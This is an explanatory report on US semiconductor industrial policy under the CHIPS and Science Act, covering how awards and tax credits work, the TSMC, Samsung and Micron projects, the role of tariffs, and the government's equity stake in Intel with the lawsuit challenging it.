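# The CHIPS and Science Act and US semiconductor industrial policy

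## What the law pays for and how a company gets the money

The CHIPS and Science Act is a US law that subsidises domestic semiconductor factories. President Joe Biden signed it on 9 August 2022. It provides about $52 billion in spending, most of it for manufacturing, and a tax credit for companies that build chip factories or plants making chipmaking equipment. The Department of Commerce negotiates the manufacturing awards one company at a time. The tax credit follows a fixed formula, and any company that meets the conditions can claim it.

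### How a chip is made

A chip is usually smaller than a postage stamp and holds billions of components that control the flow of electric current. Engineers first design its circuits with specialised software. Many well-known chip companies only design chips. Nvidia, for example, owns no chip factories and hires a foundry, a company (or part of one) that makes chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan.

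A chip factory is called a fab. Its machines build circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer, a thin polished disc, by projecting a pattern onto the surface with light, etching it and adding material. Each generation of this technology is called a node and is identified by a size in nanometres or a maker's label, such as TSMC's N4 or Intel's 18A. The newest nodes are called leading-edge. Some fabs make logic chips, which compute, and others make memory chips, which store the data that logic chips work on.

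Finished wafers then go to assembly, testing and packaging, where machines cut them into individual chips, check that they work and enclose them so they can connect to other devices. Advanced packaging joins several chips closely in one unit. AI accelerators, the processors for training and running AI models, depend on advanced packaging because they must exchange data very quickly with the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. Unfinished chips often cross borders between these stages, so a fab in Arizona is not enough on its own to produce a finished AI accelerator in the United States.

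### Why Congress acted

American companies still lead in chip design and in much of the equipment that fabs use. But the US share of world fabrication capacity fell from around 37% in 1990 to approximately 10% in 2022, while Taiwan and South Korea took much of the new capacity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). A worldwide chip shortage during the COVID-19 pandemic showed how vulnerable this had left American manufacturers. Members of Congress also worried about competition with China and about where the military would get chips for its weapons.

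Congress created the subsidy programme in the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2021, which gave the Secretary of Commerce the power to support chip factories but no money. The CHIPS Act funded the programme in 2022.

### Where the $52 billion goes

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Factories and equipment | $39 billion |
| Research and development | $11 billion |
| Defence fund, for military microelectronics | $2 billion |
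| International fund, for work with allies on supply chains and secure telecommunications | $0.5 billion |
| Workforce and education fund | $0.2 billion |
| **Total** | **$52.7 billion** |

Most of the $39 billion is available as direct funding, which companies do not have to repay. Commerce may use up to $6 billion of it to support loans and loan guarantees. That sum has to cover only the government's expected cost of lending, not the full amount lent, so it can support as much as $75 billion in credit. A 2024 spending law set aside $3.5 billion of the $39 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make leading-edge chips for defence and intelligence, leaving $35.5 billion for the commercial programme.

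The research money was meant mainly for a national semiconductor technology centre, a packaging programme, new manufacturing institutes and research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within Commerce. Commerce has since cancelled research awards worth about $7.8 billion.

The "Science" part of the Act is far larger than the chip part, at roughly $170 billion over five years for bodies such as the National Science Foundation, but nearly all of that is only authorised. An authorisation sets a limit on future funding, and an agency can't spend any of it until Congress passes a separate appropriation. The Act itself appropriated the chip money, so companies could start applying within months.

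### From application to payment

Bosch, the German engineering group, has been through the whole award procedure. It sought support to expand and modernise a plant in California that will make silicon-carbide power chips, a kind that handles high voltages. NIST had published its call for applications from chip manufacturers in February 2023 and accepted them until 18 June 2024. Commerce judged applicants on six criteria:

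- the effect on economic and national security
- commercial viability, including likely customers
- the company's financial strength
- technical readiness, including construction plans and permits
- plans for hiring and training workers
- wider benefits, such as community investment

The first of these counted most in the newest awards, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) explains that, to set the amount, Commerce considered the award as a share of the project's total cost, along with expected profits, risks and other subsidies. Since August 2025 Commerce has also considered how much equity a company will give in return, as shares or as warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set in advance.

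If Commerce thinks an applicant is reasonably likely to succeed, the two sign a non-binding preliminary memorandum of terms. Commerce then carries out due diligence on the proposal and, if satisfied, negotiates the final award. It signed its first preliminary memorandum in December 2023, ten months after the call for applications, and announced its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the Act became law.

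Bosch's final award was for $225 million. Official lists differ on whether the award is final because they stop at different dates. The Congressional Research Service, using public records as of June 2026, listed Bosch and Powerex, a Pennsylvania company that packages power chips, among 12 companies that still had only a preliminary memorandum. GAO's list, which is newer and a better guide, used Commerce's own documents and counted both as final awards by 15 July 2026.

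Even a final award does not put the whole sum in the company's account. The company spends its own money first and collects the award in instalments as it completes milestones, which may be steps in construction, the installation of equipment or a minimum level of output. Three kinds of date govern the payments:

- **Anticipated completion date:** when the company expects to finish a milestone. Missing it carries no loss of funding.
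- **Due date:** the last day on which finishing the milestone still earns the payment.
- **Clawback date:** the deadline for the entire project. If the company misses it, the government may demand back what it has already paid.

Suppose a company expects to install its first machines by June 2027 and has a due date of December 2028. If it finishes in March 2028, it gets the instalment later than planned, but it loses the instalment if it finishes in 2029.

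By April 2026, excluding Intel, 11 companies had received payments for 24 completed milestones. They completed 11 of those milestones after the anticipated dates, but met the due date for every milestone that had one. Another 125 milestones were in progress, nine of them already past their anticipated dates. This record is decent, but the test is lenient, because none of the unfinished milestones had reached its due date and due dates can move. One company, which GAO does not name, renegotiated all three kinds of date for two projects and will now finish both two years later than it first agreed. It said it wanted to make room for a new project elsewhere that could start up sooner.

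### Upside sharing

Many awards also include upside sharing, which requires a company to pay the government part of any profit above an agreed threshold. By July 2025 Commerce had negotiated this term for 27 of the 40 projects it was then funding. Commerce did not expect to collect much money from it. According to GAO, the purpose was to get applicants to forecast their profits honestly.

An applicant knows its business better than Commerce does, and a project that looks barely profitable seems to need a bigger subsidy. A company might privately expect a fab to earn $5 billion but put $3 billion in its application. Without upside sharing, the low forecast may win it a larger grant without any penalty. If the government takes a share of everything above, say, $3.5 billion, the company may have to hand back part of what it gained. This makes a truthful forecast safer, and ideally the government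 never receives a payment.

Commerce has since removed the term from two projects and revised it for a third. It had already used the forecasts to set those awards, so removing the term spares the company a penalty but doesn't make the original grant more accurate. If future applicants expect the same treatment, they have less reason to be candid.

### How much Commerce has awarded and paid

By 15 July 2026, Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects, around 89% of the $35.5 billion available. Three companies had also received loans, worth $6.8 billion in total. According to the Congressional Research Service, 59% of award money as of January 2025 was for leading-edge logic chips and 20% was for leading-edge memory. The nine projects added since July 2025 are small compared with the earlier awards, and most are in other areas, such as magnet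 manufacturing and metal refining.

Payments lag well behind awards. Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion by April 2026, or 42% of the $31.2 billion it had awarded. The share is lower under the ordinary procedure. Intel received $7.865 billion of the total under a special agreement that dropped its remaining milestones, while other companies had received about $5.2 billion of some $23.3 billion, or 22%. Slow payment is to be expected because the program pays for finished work. Of the 36 projects outside Intel that had awards by April 2026, companies expected to complete only ten by the end of 2027, and the last in 2033.

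### The investment tax credit

The Section 48D tax credit gets less attention than the grants but is often worth more. It returns a fixed share of what a company spends on a chip factory or a plant that makes chipmaking equipment. The spending must be on property that loses value over time and is integral to running the plant, which includes buildings and machines but not land. Companies that only design chips do not qualify, nor do most makers of chip materials. A company can take the credit as a payment even if it owes no tax, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress*. This helps companies building new fabs, which can cost billions before they earn anything.

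In 2022, Congress set the tax credit at 25% of eligible spending, and in 2025 it raised the rate to 35%. The higher rate applies to property that enters service after 31 December 2025. A company that brought $4 billion of eligible equipment into use in 2025 and another $6 billion in 2027 would get $1 billion for the first part and $2.1 billion for the second.

Grants usually cover a smaller share of a project's cost than the tax credit does. Samsung's award, for example, is 12.8% of its planned investment in Texas. At that rate, a $10 billion project would get a grant of $1.28 billion, a little over a third of what the credit would pay if all the spending were eligible. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate committee in June 2025 that 4% or less seemed "more appropriate", which would be at most $400 million for the same project. *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be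 Extended and Broadened* (2025), published that month by ITIF, a Washington think tank that supports the credit, called the credit more important than the entire $39 billion programme, even before the credit was increased to 35%.

Commerce took the expected tax credit into account when it set each grant. It had settled the first 40 awards by January 2025, when the credit was still 25%. The later increase to 35% gave those companies an extra $1 billion for every $10 billion spent on eligible property that entered service from 2026, with no new commitments in exchange.

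### Whether Congress has extended the credit

Congress raised the credit's rate but, as of 27 November 2026, had not extended the deadline, which requires a company to begin construction by 31 December 2026. On 19 November, Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill (S. 5809) to add five years, and it went to the Senate Finance Committee (박, 2026, *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*). The committee's Republican chairman, Mike Crapo, and its senior Democrat, Ron Wyden, had promised in August to work for an extension (Leddy, *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*). An earlier House bill, H.R. 6055, would extend the credit through 2031 and open it to makers of chip materials.

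Supporters say that other countries are competing for the same factories. Leddy cites the industry association SEMI, which points to incentives in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, argues that a fab takes years to plan and build, so a long-lasting credit does more to attract new fabs than a brief increase in the rate. He wants the credit to run until 2032.

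In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) calls the credit a subsidy for data centres and the AI boom and wants Congress to let it expire. The credit goes to companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment, so it subsidises data centres indirectly at most. But demand for AI chips is strong, so it is fair to ask how many of these factories companies would build without the credit.

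Expiry would affect only plants that break ground in January 2027 or later. A company that starts construction before then can still claim the credit on eligible equipment it installs in later years. The deadline therefore gives companies a reason to start work this year on sites they might otherwise have left until later.

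## TSMC, Samsung and Micron: three awards and what was built

After Intel, the largest CHIPS Act awards went to TSMC, Micron and Samsung. TSMC is building logic fabs in Arizona, Samsung has two logic sites in Texas, and Micron is building memory fabs in Idaho and New York. Each company has missed at least one of the dates it first announced.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020 for a $12 billion project. By December 2022 it planned two fabs for about $40 billion, and by November 2024, when Commerce completed the award, three for more than $65 billion. The award provides up to $6.6 billion in direct funding and up to $5 billion in loans. TSMC raised the plan to $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026, with no increase in the grant.

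TSMC (2022) said its first fab would start making N4 chips in 2024. In July 2023 the company delayed this to 2025 because it could not find enough workers skilled in installing fab equipment. It planned to bring specialists from Taiwan, but the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, which represented many workers on the site, objected. The two sides settled in December 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. TSMC agreed to support a training programme, and the council accepted that some specialists would come from abroad. Volume production began in late 2024, the year originally planned.

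TSMC first planned to start making 3-nanometre chips at the second fab in 2026. In January 2024 it announced a delay of at least a year, partly because it did not know how much CHIPS Act money it would get, and it later moved the date to 2028. By December 2025 TSMC was aiming for 2027 again, a change an executive attributed to "AI-related demand from our customers". On the company's October 2026 earnings call, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript, chairman C.C. Wei gave the date as the third quarter of 2027, a year later than first planned.

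| Arizona fab | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| First | Has made N4 chips in volume since late 2024 |
| Second | Building complete, equipment going in; 3-nanometre production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | Under construction; equipment due from September 2027, and volume production on the N2 and A16 nodes by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | Site preparation had begun by July 2026 |
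| Fifth | TSMC broke ground on 4 December 2026 but gave no production date |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the dates for equipment, and *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) gives the production targets for the later fabs.

The $265 billion would pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants and a research centre. President Trump put the total at $365 billion at the December ceremony, but he had counted the July increase twice. TSMC confirmed the lower figure, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026), although the White House stood by the higher one. About 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond will be in Arizona once it finishes all its announced fabs.

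### What it costs to make chips in Arizona

The best public evidence on cost is TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Wendell Huang forecast that new overseas fabs would lower this margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in their early stages and 3 to 4 points later.

TSMC's revenue that quarter was $40.2 billion, so losing 2 to 3 points of gross margin would reduce profit by roughly $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter. At that rate, the lost profit would exceed the $6.6 billion grant in about two years or less. Arizona accounts for only part of the loss, because the forecast also covers TSMC's other overseas fabs. TSMC can afford the loss, since its gross margin was still 67.7%.

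The first fab's yield, the share of its chips that work, is comparable to yields in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, so wasted chips are probably not the main reason for the extra cost. A new fab also bears the cost of its buildings and machines before it reaches full output, which makes early profits erratic. TSMC's US subsidiary earned NT$4.232 billion (over $130 million) in the second quarter of 2025 and only NT$41 million (over $1 million) in the third, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025). Chen reported that by July 2026 the first fab was contributing to TSMC's profits.

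Customers pay some of the difference. Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC's prices depend partly on where it makes the chips, as the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網 (2026) reported in *台積Q3法說*.

### Samsung in Texas

Samsung announced its fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In December 2023 it moved full-scale production to 2025. Some trade publications linked the delay to the wait for federal money, which Samsung was urging the government to release faster.

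Commerce proposed $6.4 billion for Samsung in April 2024 but cut the final award that December to $4.745 billion, towards a planned investment of $37 billion. The money is for two 2-nanometre fabs and a research laboratory in Taylor, and for expanding Samsung's older site in Austin, which will make chips for aircraft, weapons and cars. NIST's *CHIPS Program Office Awards* lists $4.745 billion under each site, but the two sites share one award.

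Samsung also struggled to find customers, because most designers of leading-edge chips were already using TSMC. Taylor got its first very large order in July 2025, when Samsung signed a contract worth about $16.5 billion that runs to 2033. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, identified his company as the customer and said the fab would make its AI6 chip. As of October 2025, Samsung planned to start operations at Taylor in 2026, two years later than it first promised.

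### Micron in Idaho and New York

Micron's new fabs will make DRAM, the memory chips stacked to make HBM. Commerce awarded the company $6.165 billion in December 2024 for two fabs in Boise, Idaho, and the first two of four planned fabs in Clay, New York. In June 2025 the department added $275 million for a plant in Manassas, Virginia, bringing the total to $6.44 billion.

Micron's Idaho project is well ahead of its New York project. The Boise fabs share a site with Micron's research centre, which makes it easier to move new designs into production. In December 2025 Micron expected the first fab to produce wafers by mid-2027 and the second to be operating by the end of 2028.

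In November 2025 Micron delayed the planned opening of its first New York fab from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030. It told local media that it had based the new schedule on how long fabs had taken to build elsewhere, including TSMC's in Arizona. The county government blamed shortages of labour and supplies.

Permitting also contributed to the delay to 2030. A 2024 law exempted some CHIPS Act projects from federal environmental review, but Micron still needed one because it planned to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands. The company reportedly changed its schedule after federal officials commented on its plans to limit the damage. Work began in January 2026. Legal challenges followed, too late to have caused the delay.

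### The 4% test

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick thinks an award should be 4% or less of a project's cost. A company can meet that limit without taking a smaller grant by announcing a bigger project.

| Company and date | Direct funding | Planned investment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, November 2024 | $6.6 billion | $65 billion | 10.2% |
| TSMC, March 2025 | $6.6 billion | $165 billion | 4.0% |
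| TSMC, July 2026 | $6.6 billion | $265 billion | 2.5% |
| Micron, June 2025 | $6.44 billion | about $200 billion | 3.2% |
| Samsung, December 2024 | $4.745 billion | $37 billion | 12.8% |

TSMC met the test without giving up any money, and Micron met it while receiving more. Samsung has not announced a change to its plan. To bring its grant down to 4% of its investment, it would have to raise the investment to about $119 billion or accept a grant of less than $1.5 billion. Only two of the first 40 projects were originally awarded grants worth 5% or less of their expected cost. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no company that had publicly given up part of its award to meet the test.

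The lower percentages don't necessarily mean the government got a better deal. TSMC's grant is for its first three fabs and still covers about 10% of their original cost. The additional $200 billion is a plan without a fixed timetable. When an analyst asked in July 2026 when the new Arizona capacity would open, Wei replied that the schedule "will depend on the market situation".

A larger plan can also cost the government more through the investment tax credit. If all of an extra $200 billion in spending qualified for the 35% credit, TSMC would receive $70 billion, more than ten times its grant. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab less than four weeks before the credit's construction deadline.

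### Did the subsidies cause the investment?

TSMC chose Arizona two years before the CHIPS Act became law, and Samsung announced its Taylor plant nine months before. Subsidies could still have influenced these decisions, because companies could see that Congress was preparing them. GlobalFoundries, a foundry that later won an award, reportedly waited for the Act to pass before submitting construction plans for a new fab in New York.

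Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2026), in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), looked for an effect on hiring. The three economists used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over the same period. If both groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, the extra growth in one of them is an estimate of the policy's effect. They made two comparisons:

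- Counties that already had semiconductor facilities gained about 110 more semiconductor jobs each than other counties with high-tech industries.
- Counties with fabs, which stood to receive most of the money, gained about 180 more each than counties with other kinds of semiconductor facility.

From these results, the economists estimate that the Act created 15,000 to 16,000 semiconductor jobs nationally and another 15,000 to 30,000 in related industries. The national semiconductor figure is roughly the 110 jobs per county from the first comparison multiplied by 149 counties, or about 16,400. Construction employment also rose, but the evidence on total employment and economic output in those counties is mixed.

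The extra hiring began in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill, 14 months before the Act became law and two and a half years before Commerce signed its first preliminary agreement. The economists take this as a sign that companies hired in anticipation of subsidies, which is plausible because a fab takes years to plan and staff. But June 2021 was also during the worldwide chip shortage, when chipmakers had good reason to hire anyway. The second comparison reduces this problem because both groups of counties had a chip industry, but it doesn't eliminate the problem, because a chip shortage gives fabs more reason to hire than it gives design offices.

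The gains may not have lasted either. Employment in the industry stayed between about 200,000 and 205,000 through 2024, then fell to about 190,000 by early 2025, according to NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act*. The fall was almost as large as the estimated gain, although employment might have been even lower without the Act.

In *Where the CHIPS Fall*, Wu and Liu (2026) studied Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix and has attracted about $300 billion in investment commitments. They found large gains in total employment but no measurable net change in semiconductor manufacturing jobs, because cuts at older plants offset hiring at new ones. New fabs can therefore add capacity without adding many factory jobs, so employment is a poor measure of how much the subsidies built.

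### Customer demand

Wei said TSMC's latest expansion, the extra $100 billion he announced in July 2026, was to support "strong multi-year demand" from leading American customers. The second fab's schedule fits this explanation, since TSMC brought production forward as orders for AI chips grew.

Demand explains why TSMC is building so many fabs, but it doesn't explain as well why some of them are in Arizona. The company is also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, where its costs are lower. If it only wanted to fill orders cheaply, it would have reason to build more of them there, unless it ran short of land, power or workers. Some customers may be willing to pay more for American-made chips, perhaps to protect their supply in case of a war over Taiwan or to avoid tariffs. In that case, demand for chips from Arizona is partly a result of government policy.

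### Tariffs and the agreement with Taiwan

The Trump administration gives tariffs much of the credit. When TSMC added the first $100 billion in March 2025, Trump said chips from Taiwan would otherwise face a 25% tariff. Lutnick credited the tariffs for the investment, CBS News reported, but he also said the earlier grant had "encouraged" TSMC.

The tariff that took effect in January 2026 was much narrower than threatened. Trump imposed it under Section 232, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. It charges 25% on a small group of advanced logic chips and exempts those for use in US data centres. The tariff barely affected the $143.2 billion of computer processing units imported in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). A government review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but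 the administration had not published it by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

In September Lutnick said that a broader chip tariff was coming and would exempt companies committed to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. In early December Trump threatened companies without American factories with tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry.

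Under an agreement announced in January 2026, the United States cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%. In return, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees. The companies' investment includes the $100 billion that TSMC announced in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. slashes Taiwan tariffs in new semiconductor trade deal*.

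The agreement also ties relief from Section 232 tariffs to how much capacity a company builds. A Taiwanese company building a US fab can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the chip tariff during construction, and up to 1.5 times its capacity once the fab is finished. A company building a fab for 100,000 wafers a year could import the equivalent of 250,000 a year duty-free during construction and 150,000 afterwards. This gives TSMC a reason to keep building, but the allowance is worth much more if the government ends the data-centre exemption.

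The US Trade Representative has proposed tariffs of up to 25% on South Korean goods under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. The direct effect on Samsung and its rival SK hynix should be limited, because the proposal excludes products already covered by Section 232, including semiconductors, as 안 (2026) explained in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, nevertheless presents the proposal as a threat to both companies.

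Despite tariff threats, Solidigm, an SK hynix subsidiary, has dropped a plan to spend about $45 billion on two memory fabs in New York. It had hoped to pay for them partly with profits from a larger plant in China, but SK hynix could not get US permission to ship more American equipment there.

TSMC had planned its first three fabs before Trump returned to office, so his second-term tariffs cannot have prompted them. The grant more likely influenced the second and third, since TSMC delayed one partly over the award and planned the other while negotiating it. The causes of the later $200 billion are harder to separate because the tariff threats, the larger tax credit and the surge in AI orders came close together. TSMC's own account is useful but not decisive, because the company has good reason to please both its customers and the US government.

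## Intel and the change from grants to government shareholdings

Intel won the largest CHIPS Act award, $7.865 billion in direct funding, in November 2024. The money was for fabs in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon, where the company planned to invest more than $100 billion. Two months earlier, Intel had won up to $3 billion from the Secure Enclave program, a figure that later rose to about $3.2 billion. In August 2025, the Trump administration agreed to release the money Intel had not yet received from both awards in return for about 10% of the company.

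### Intel before the deal

Intel both designs and makes chips. It was the world's largest chipmaker for more than two decades, but TSMC had overtaken it by 2017. Intel had also declined to make chips for the iPhone and largely missed the AI boom. In 2021 Pat Gelsinger, then its chief executive, set up a foundry business, which required Intel to spend heavily on fabs before it had the orders to fill them.

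In October 2024 Intel reported a quarterly loss of $16.6 billion. Its shares had lost about half their value that year by early December, when Gelsinger left. Lip-Bu Tan, a former head of the chip-design software company Cadence, took over in March 2025.

A grant makes a fab cheaper to build but doesn't bring in orders. Intel had promised to open its Ohio fab in 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, in February 2025 it postponed the opening to 2030, citing its own needs and market demand, and in July it repeated that it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more customers.

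Payments had also stopped. Intel had received about $2.2 billion by March 2025, when the administration put the rest on hold to renegotiate.

### August 2025

On 7 August 2025 President Trump called on Tan to resign over his ties to China. Tan went to the White House on 11 August to defend himself. Trump later said that he had asked for 10% of Intel at that meeting and that Tan had agreed to consider it. By 15 August the press was reporting on the talks (Lichtenberg 2025, *Days after Intel CEO meets with Trump*).

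About a week after the meeting, David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, verbally offered Intel $8.9 billion in funding it had already won in exchange for roughly a tenth of its stock. Intel's notes and board minutes from the following days became public through a shareholder lawsuit, and WIRED reported on them in November 2026. According to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), Shapiro told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Trump expected to announce the deal that Friday.

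Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but warned that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. He also advised Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The directors found the proposed terms "not, in their current form, attractive to the company", but approved a deal two days later, on Friday 22 August.

### The terms

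| Money released | Shares in return | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| $5.695 billion, the unpaid part of the main award | 274.6 million | $20.74 |
| $3.175 billion from Secure Enclave | 158.7 million | $20.00 |
| **$8.870 billion** | **433.3 million** | **$20.47** |

Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the deal, which made the government's stake worth about $10.7 billion and its discount about $1.9 billion. Trump wrote three days later that the United States had paid nothing for the stake, while Intel called the deal an $8.9 billion investment. They disagreed about how to count money that the government had already awarded as grants.

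Intel issued the first batch of shares on 27 August, the day it received the full $5.695 billion (Intel, 2025). It put the second batch in escrow, and Commerce gets one of those shares for every $20 of Secure Enclave money it pays. Intel still has to meet that programme's conditions. If some of the money is never paid, for whatever reason, Commerce gets half of the remaining shares free and Intel cancels the rest. If $1 billion went unpaid, for instance, 50 million shares would remain and Commerce would receive 25 million of them.

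Commerce also received a warrant, expiring in August 2030, to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51%. If Intel gave up control with its shares at $57.40, their price in late November 2026, the government could buy about $13.8 billion of stock for $4.8 billion. Other shareholders would bear that $9 billion cost, so they have a reason to oppose a sale of the foundry business. The deterrent is weakest when Intel is in trouble, which is also when it would be most tempted to sell. At the August 2025 share price, the same right was worth only about $1.2 billion, and below $20 it would be worth nothing.

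The government has no seat on the board and must normally vote as the board recommends. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) lists exceptions for votes that would breach the agreement or damage the company's relationship with the government. Commerce could not sell shares for the first year and may now sell them only through offerings to many investors.

In return, Commerce dropped every milestone Intel had not yet met. It agreed to treat Intel's six projects as complete once the company had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, and it found that Intel had already done so. Commerce therefore counts the Ohio project as complete, although Intel does not plan to open the fab until 2030. Intel no longer has to report progress on the old milestones, according to GAO. The deal also ended the government's right to reclaim the first $2.2 billion or share in profits under the original award. By April 2026,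 Intel had received 60% of the direct funding Commerce had paid out.

### The case for the deal and the objections

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that taxpayers should share in any recovery at Intel. "We should get an equity stake for our money," he told CNBC, as Fortune (2025) reported. The deal appealed to Intel because it provided cash. Most of the $5.7 billion had depended on future milestones, and with its Ohio project delayed until 2030, some payments could have been years away. Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, also said the deal would discourage a sale of the foundry.

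Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, objected to the lack of conditions. In a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she pointed out that the original award had required Intel to work with unions, expand childcare and generally avoid buying back its shares for five years. It had also tied payments to construction. She did not object to shareholdings in principle, and in 2022 had supported an amendment that would have required Commerce to take shares, warrants or senior debt in exchange for CHIPS Act money.

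Warren also called the stake an extremely risky investment, though the government has so far gained from the rise in Intel's shares. The evidence better supports her complaint about conditions, because GAO confirmed that the construction milestones are gone. As she acknowledged, Intel still cannot spend CHIPS Act money on dividends or buybacks. But it can easily comply by spending the federal money on fabs and using other cash for buybacks.

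According to Fortune, Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute worried instead that technology companies might feel pressure to buy inferior chips from Intel to please Trump. Shapiro's remark about customers makes this more plausible, but it doesn't show that the government has pressed anyone to buy from Intel.

The deal could also cause Intel trouble abroad. The company earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and it warned investors that having the US government as a major shareholder could expose it to foreign subsidy laws. Other governments that had promised it grants might ask for shares too.

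### Paisner v. Tan

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the company's directors and the Commerce Department in a Delaware state court in March 2026 to have the government's shares canceled. His suit is a derivative action, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. Commerce moved the case to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026).

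In the *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), Paisner argues that no law authorises the government to acquire stock in Intel. The Justice Department replies that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). Congress left out of the law a 2022 amendment that Warren supported, but this doesn't settle the question, because lawmakers may have opposed shareholdings or may only have not wanted to make them compulsory.

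Paisner also says that Intel gave up the shares for money it had already earned or had a right to receive. This is clearest for $850 million, which Intel had requested by June 2025 for work it had done. Intel had a contract for the other $4.8 billion or so of the main award but still had to meet milestones to collect it, so it benefited from getting that money early and without those conditions. It is harder to see what Intel gained for the 158.7 million Secure Enclave shares, because it must still meet the programme's original terms to be paid.

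The complaint describes the deal as extortion. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Shapiro's warning supports Paisner's account, but the minutes do not rule out Intel's, because the directors objected to the terms "in their current form" and the terms may have improved over the next two days.

Paisner also objects to the voting agreement, under which the government normally votes its 9.9% stake in support of the directors. He argues that this gave the directors a benefit that other shareholders did not receive. A federal judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

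### What the stake is worth

On 15 July 2026 Intel's shares closed at $102.99, which made the government's stake worth $44.6 billion. On 27 November they closed at $57.40, and the stake was worth about $24.9 billion. The lower value is still $16 billion more than the government paid, if the released grants count as the price. Both values cover all 433.3 million shares, including any still in escrow. The government would probably get less if it tried to sell so many at once.

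The worst fall came on 30 October, when the shares lost 28.58%, their biggest one-day drop since 1974. Chip stocks fell generally that day, but Intel had also issued a weak fourth-quarter forecast. It also said that it would greatly increase capital spending in 2027 and did not expect positive free cash flow, the cash left after investment. 梁 (2026), in *52年来最惨的一天，暴跌28%英特尔冤不冤？*, considers the 2027 warning the more damaging announcement.

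A gain on the government's Intel shares doesn't show that the industrial policy worked. The CHIPS Act was meant to get companies to build factories in the United States, but investors marked Intel down partly because it planned to spend more on manufacturing. If Intel cancelled the Ohio fab, the savings might raise its share price and make the taxpayers' stake more valuable, even though the country would have one fewer fab. The share price also reflects general enthusiasm for AI companies and Intel's sales of chips unrelated to the subsidised projects.

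### Intel's nodes, customers and Ohio fab

Intel's manufacturing plans depend on 18A, its newest node in production, and 14A, the next node. In August 2025 the company expected its newest Arizona fab to begin volume production by the end of the year. In October 2026 it was still increasing 18A output and preparing to spend more on 14A. Its firm orders for manufacturing equipment had risen by nearly 40% in one quarter, so it was continuing to invest despite the cash shortage.

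Intel's business has improved since the deal. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.5 billion, up 21% from a year earlier, and operating profit rose from $683 million to $2.5 billion. Data-centre revenue rose nearly 80% to $7.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026). But that division mainly sells Intel's own processors, so its growth doesn't show that the foundry is winning outside customers.

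The evidence on those customers is more limited. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel within weeks of the government's deal, Calcalist reported. The two companies planned for Intel to make products that work with Nvidia's AI systems, not Nvidia's own AI accelerators. *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Spills The Beans on Elon Musk's Problem Solving* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Tan discussed working with Musk on a 14A partnership in June 2026. The partnership could matter a great deal if it leads to large orders, but Musk's company Tesla also has a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung.

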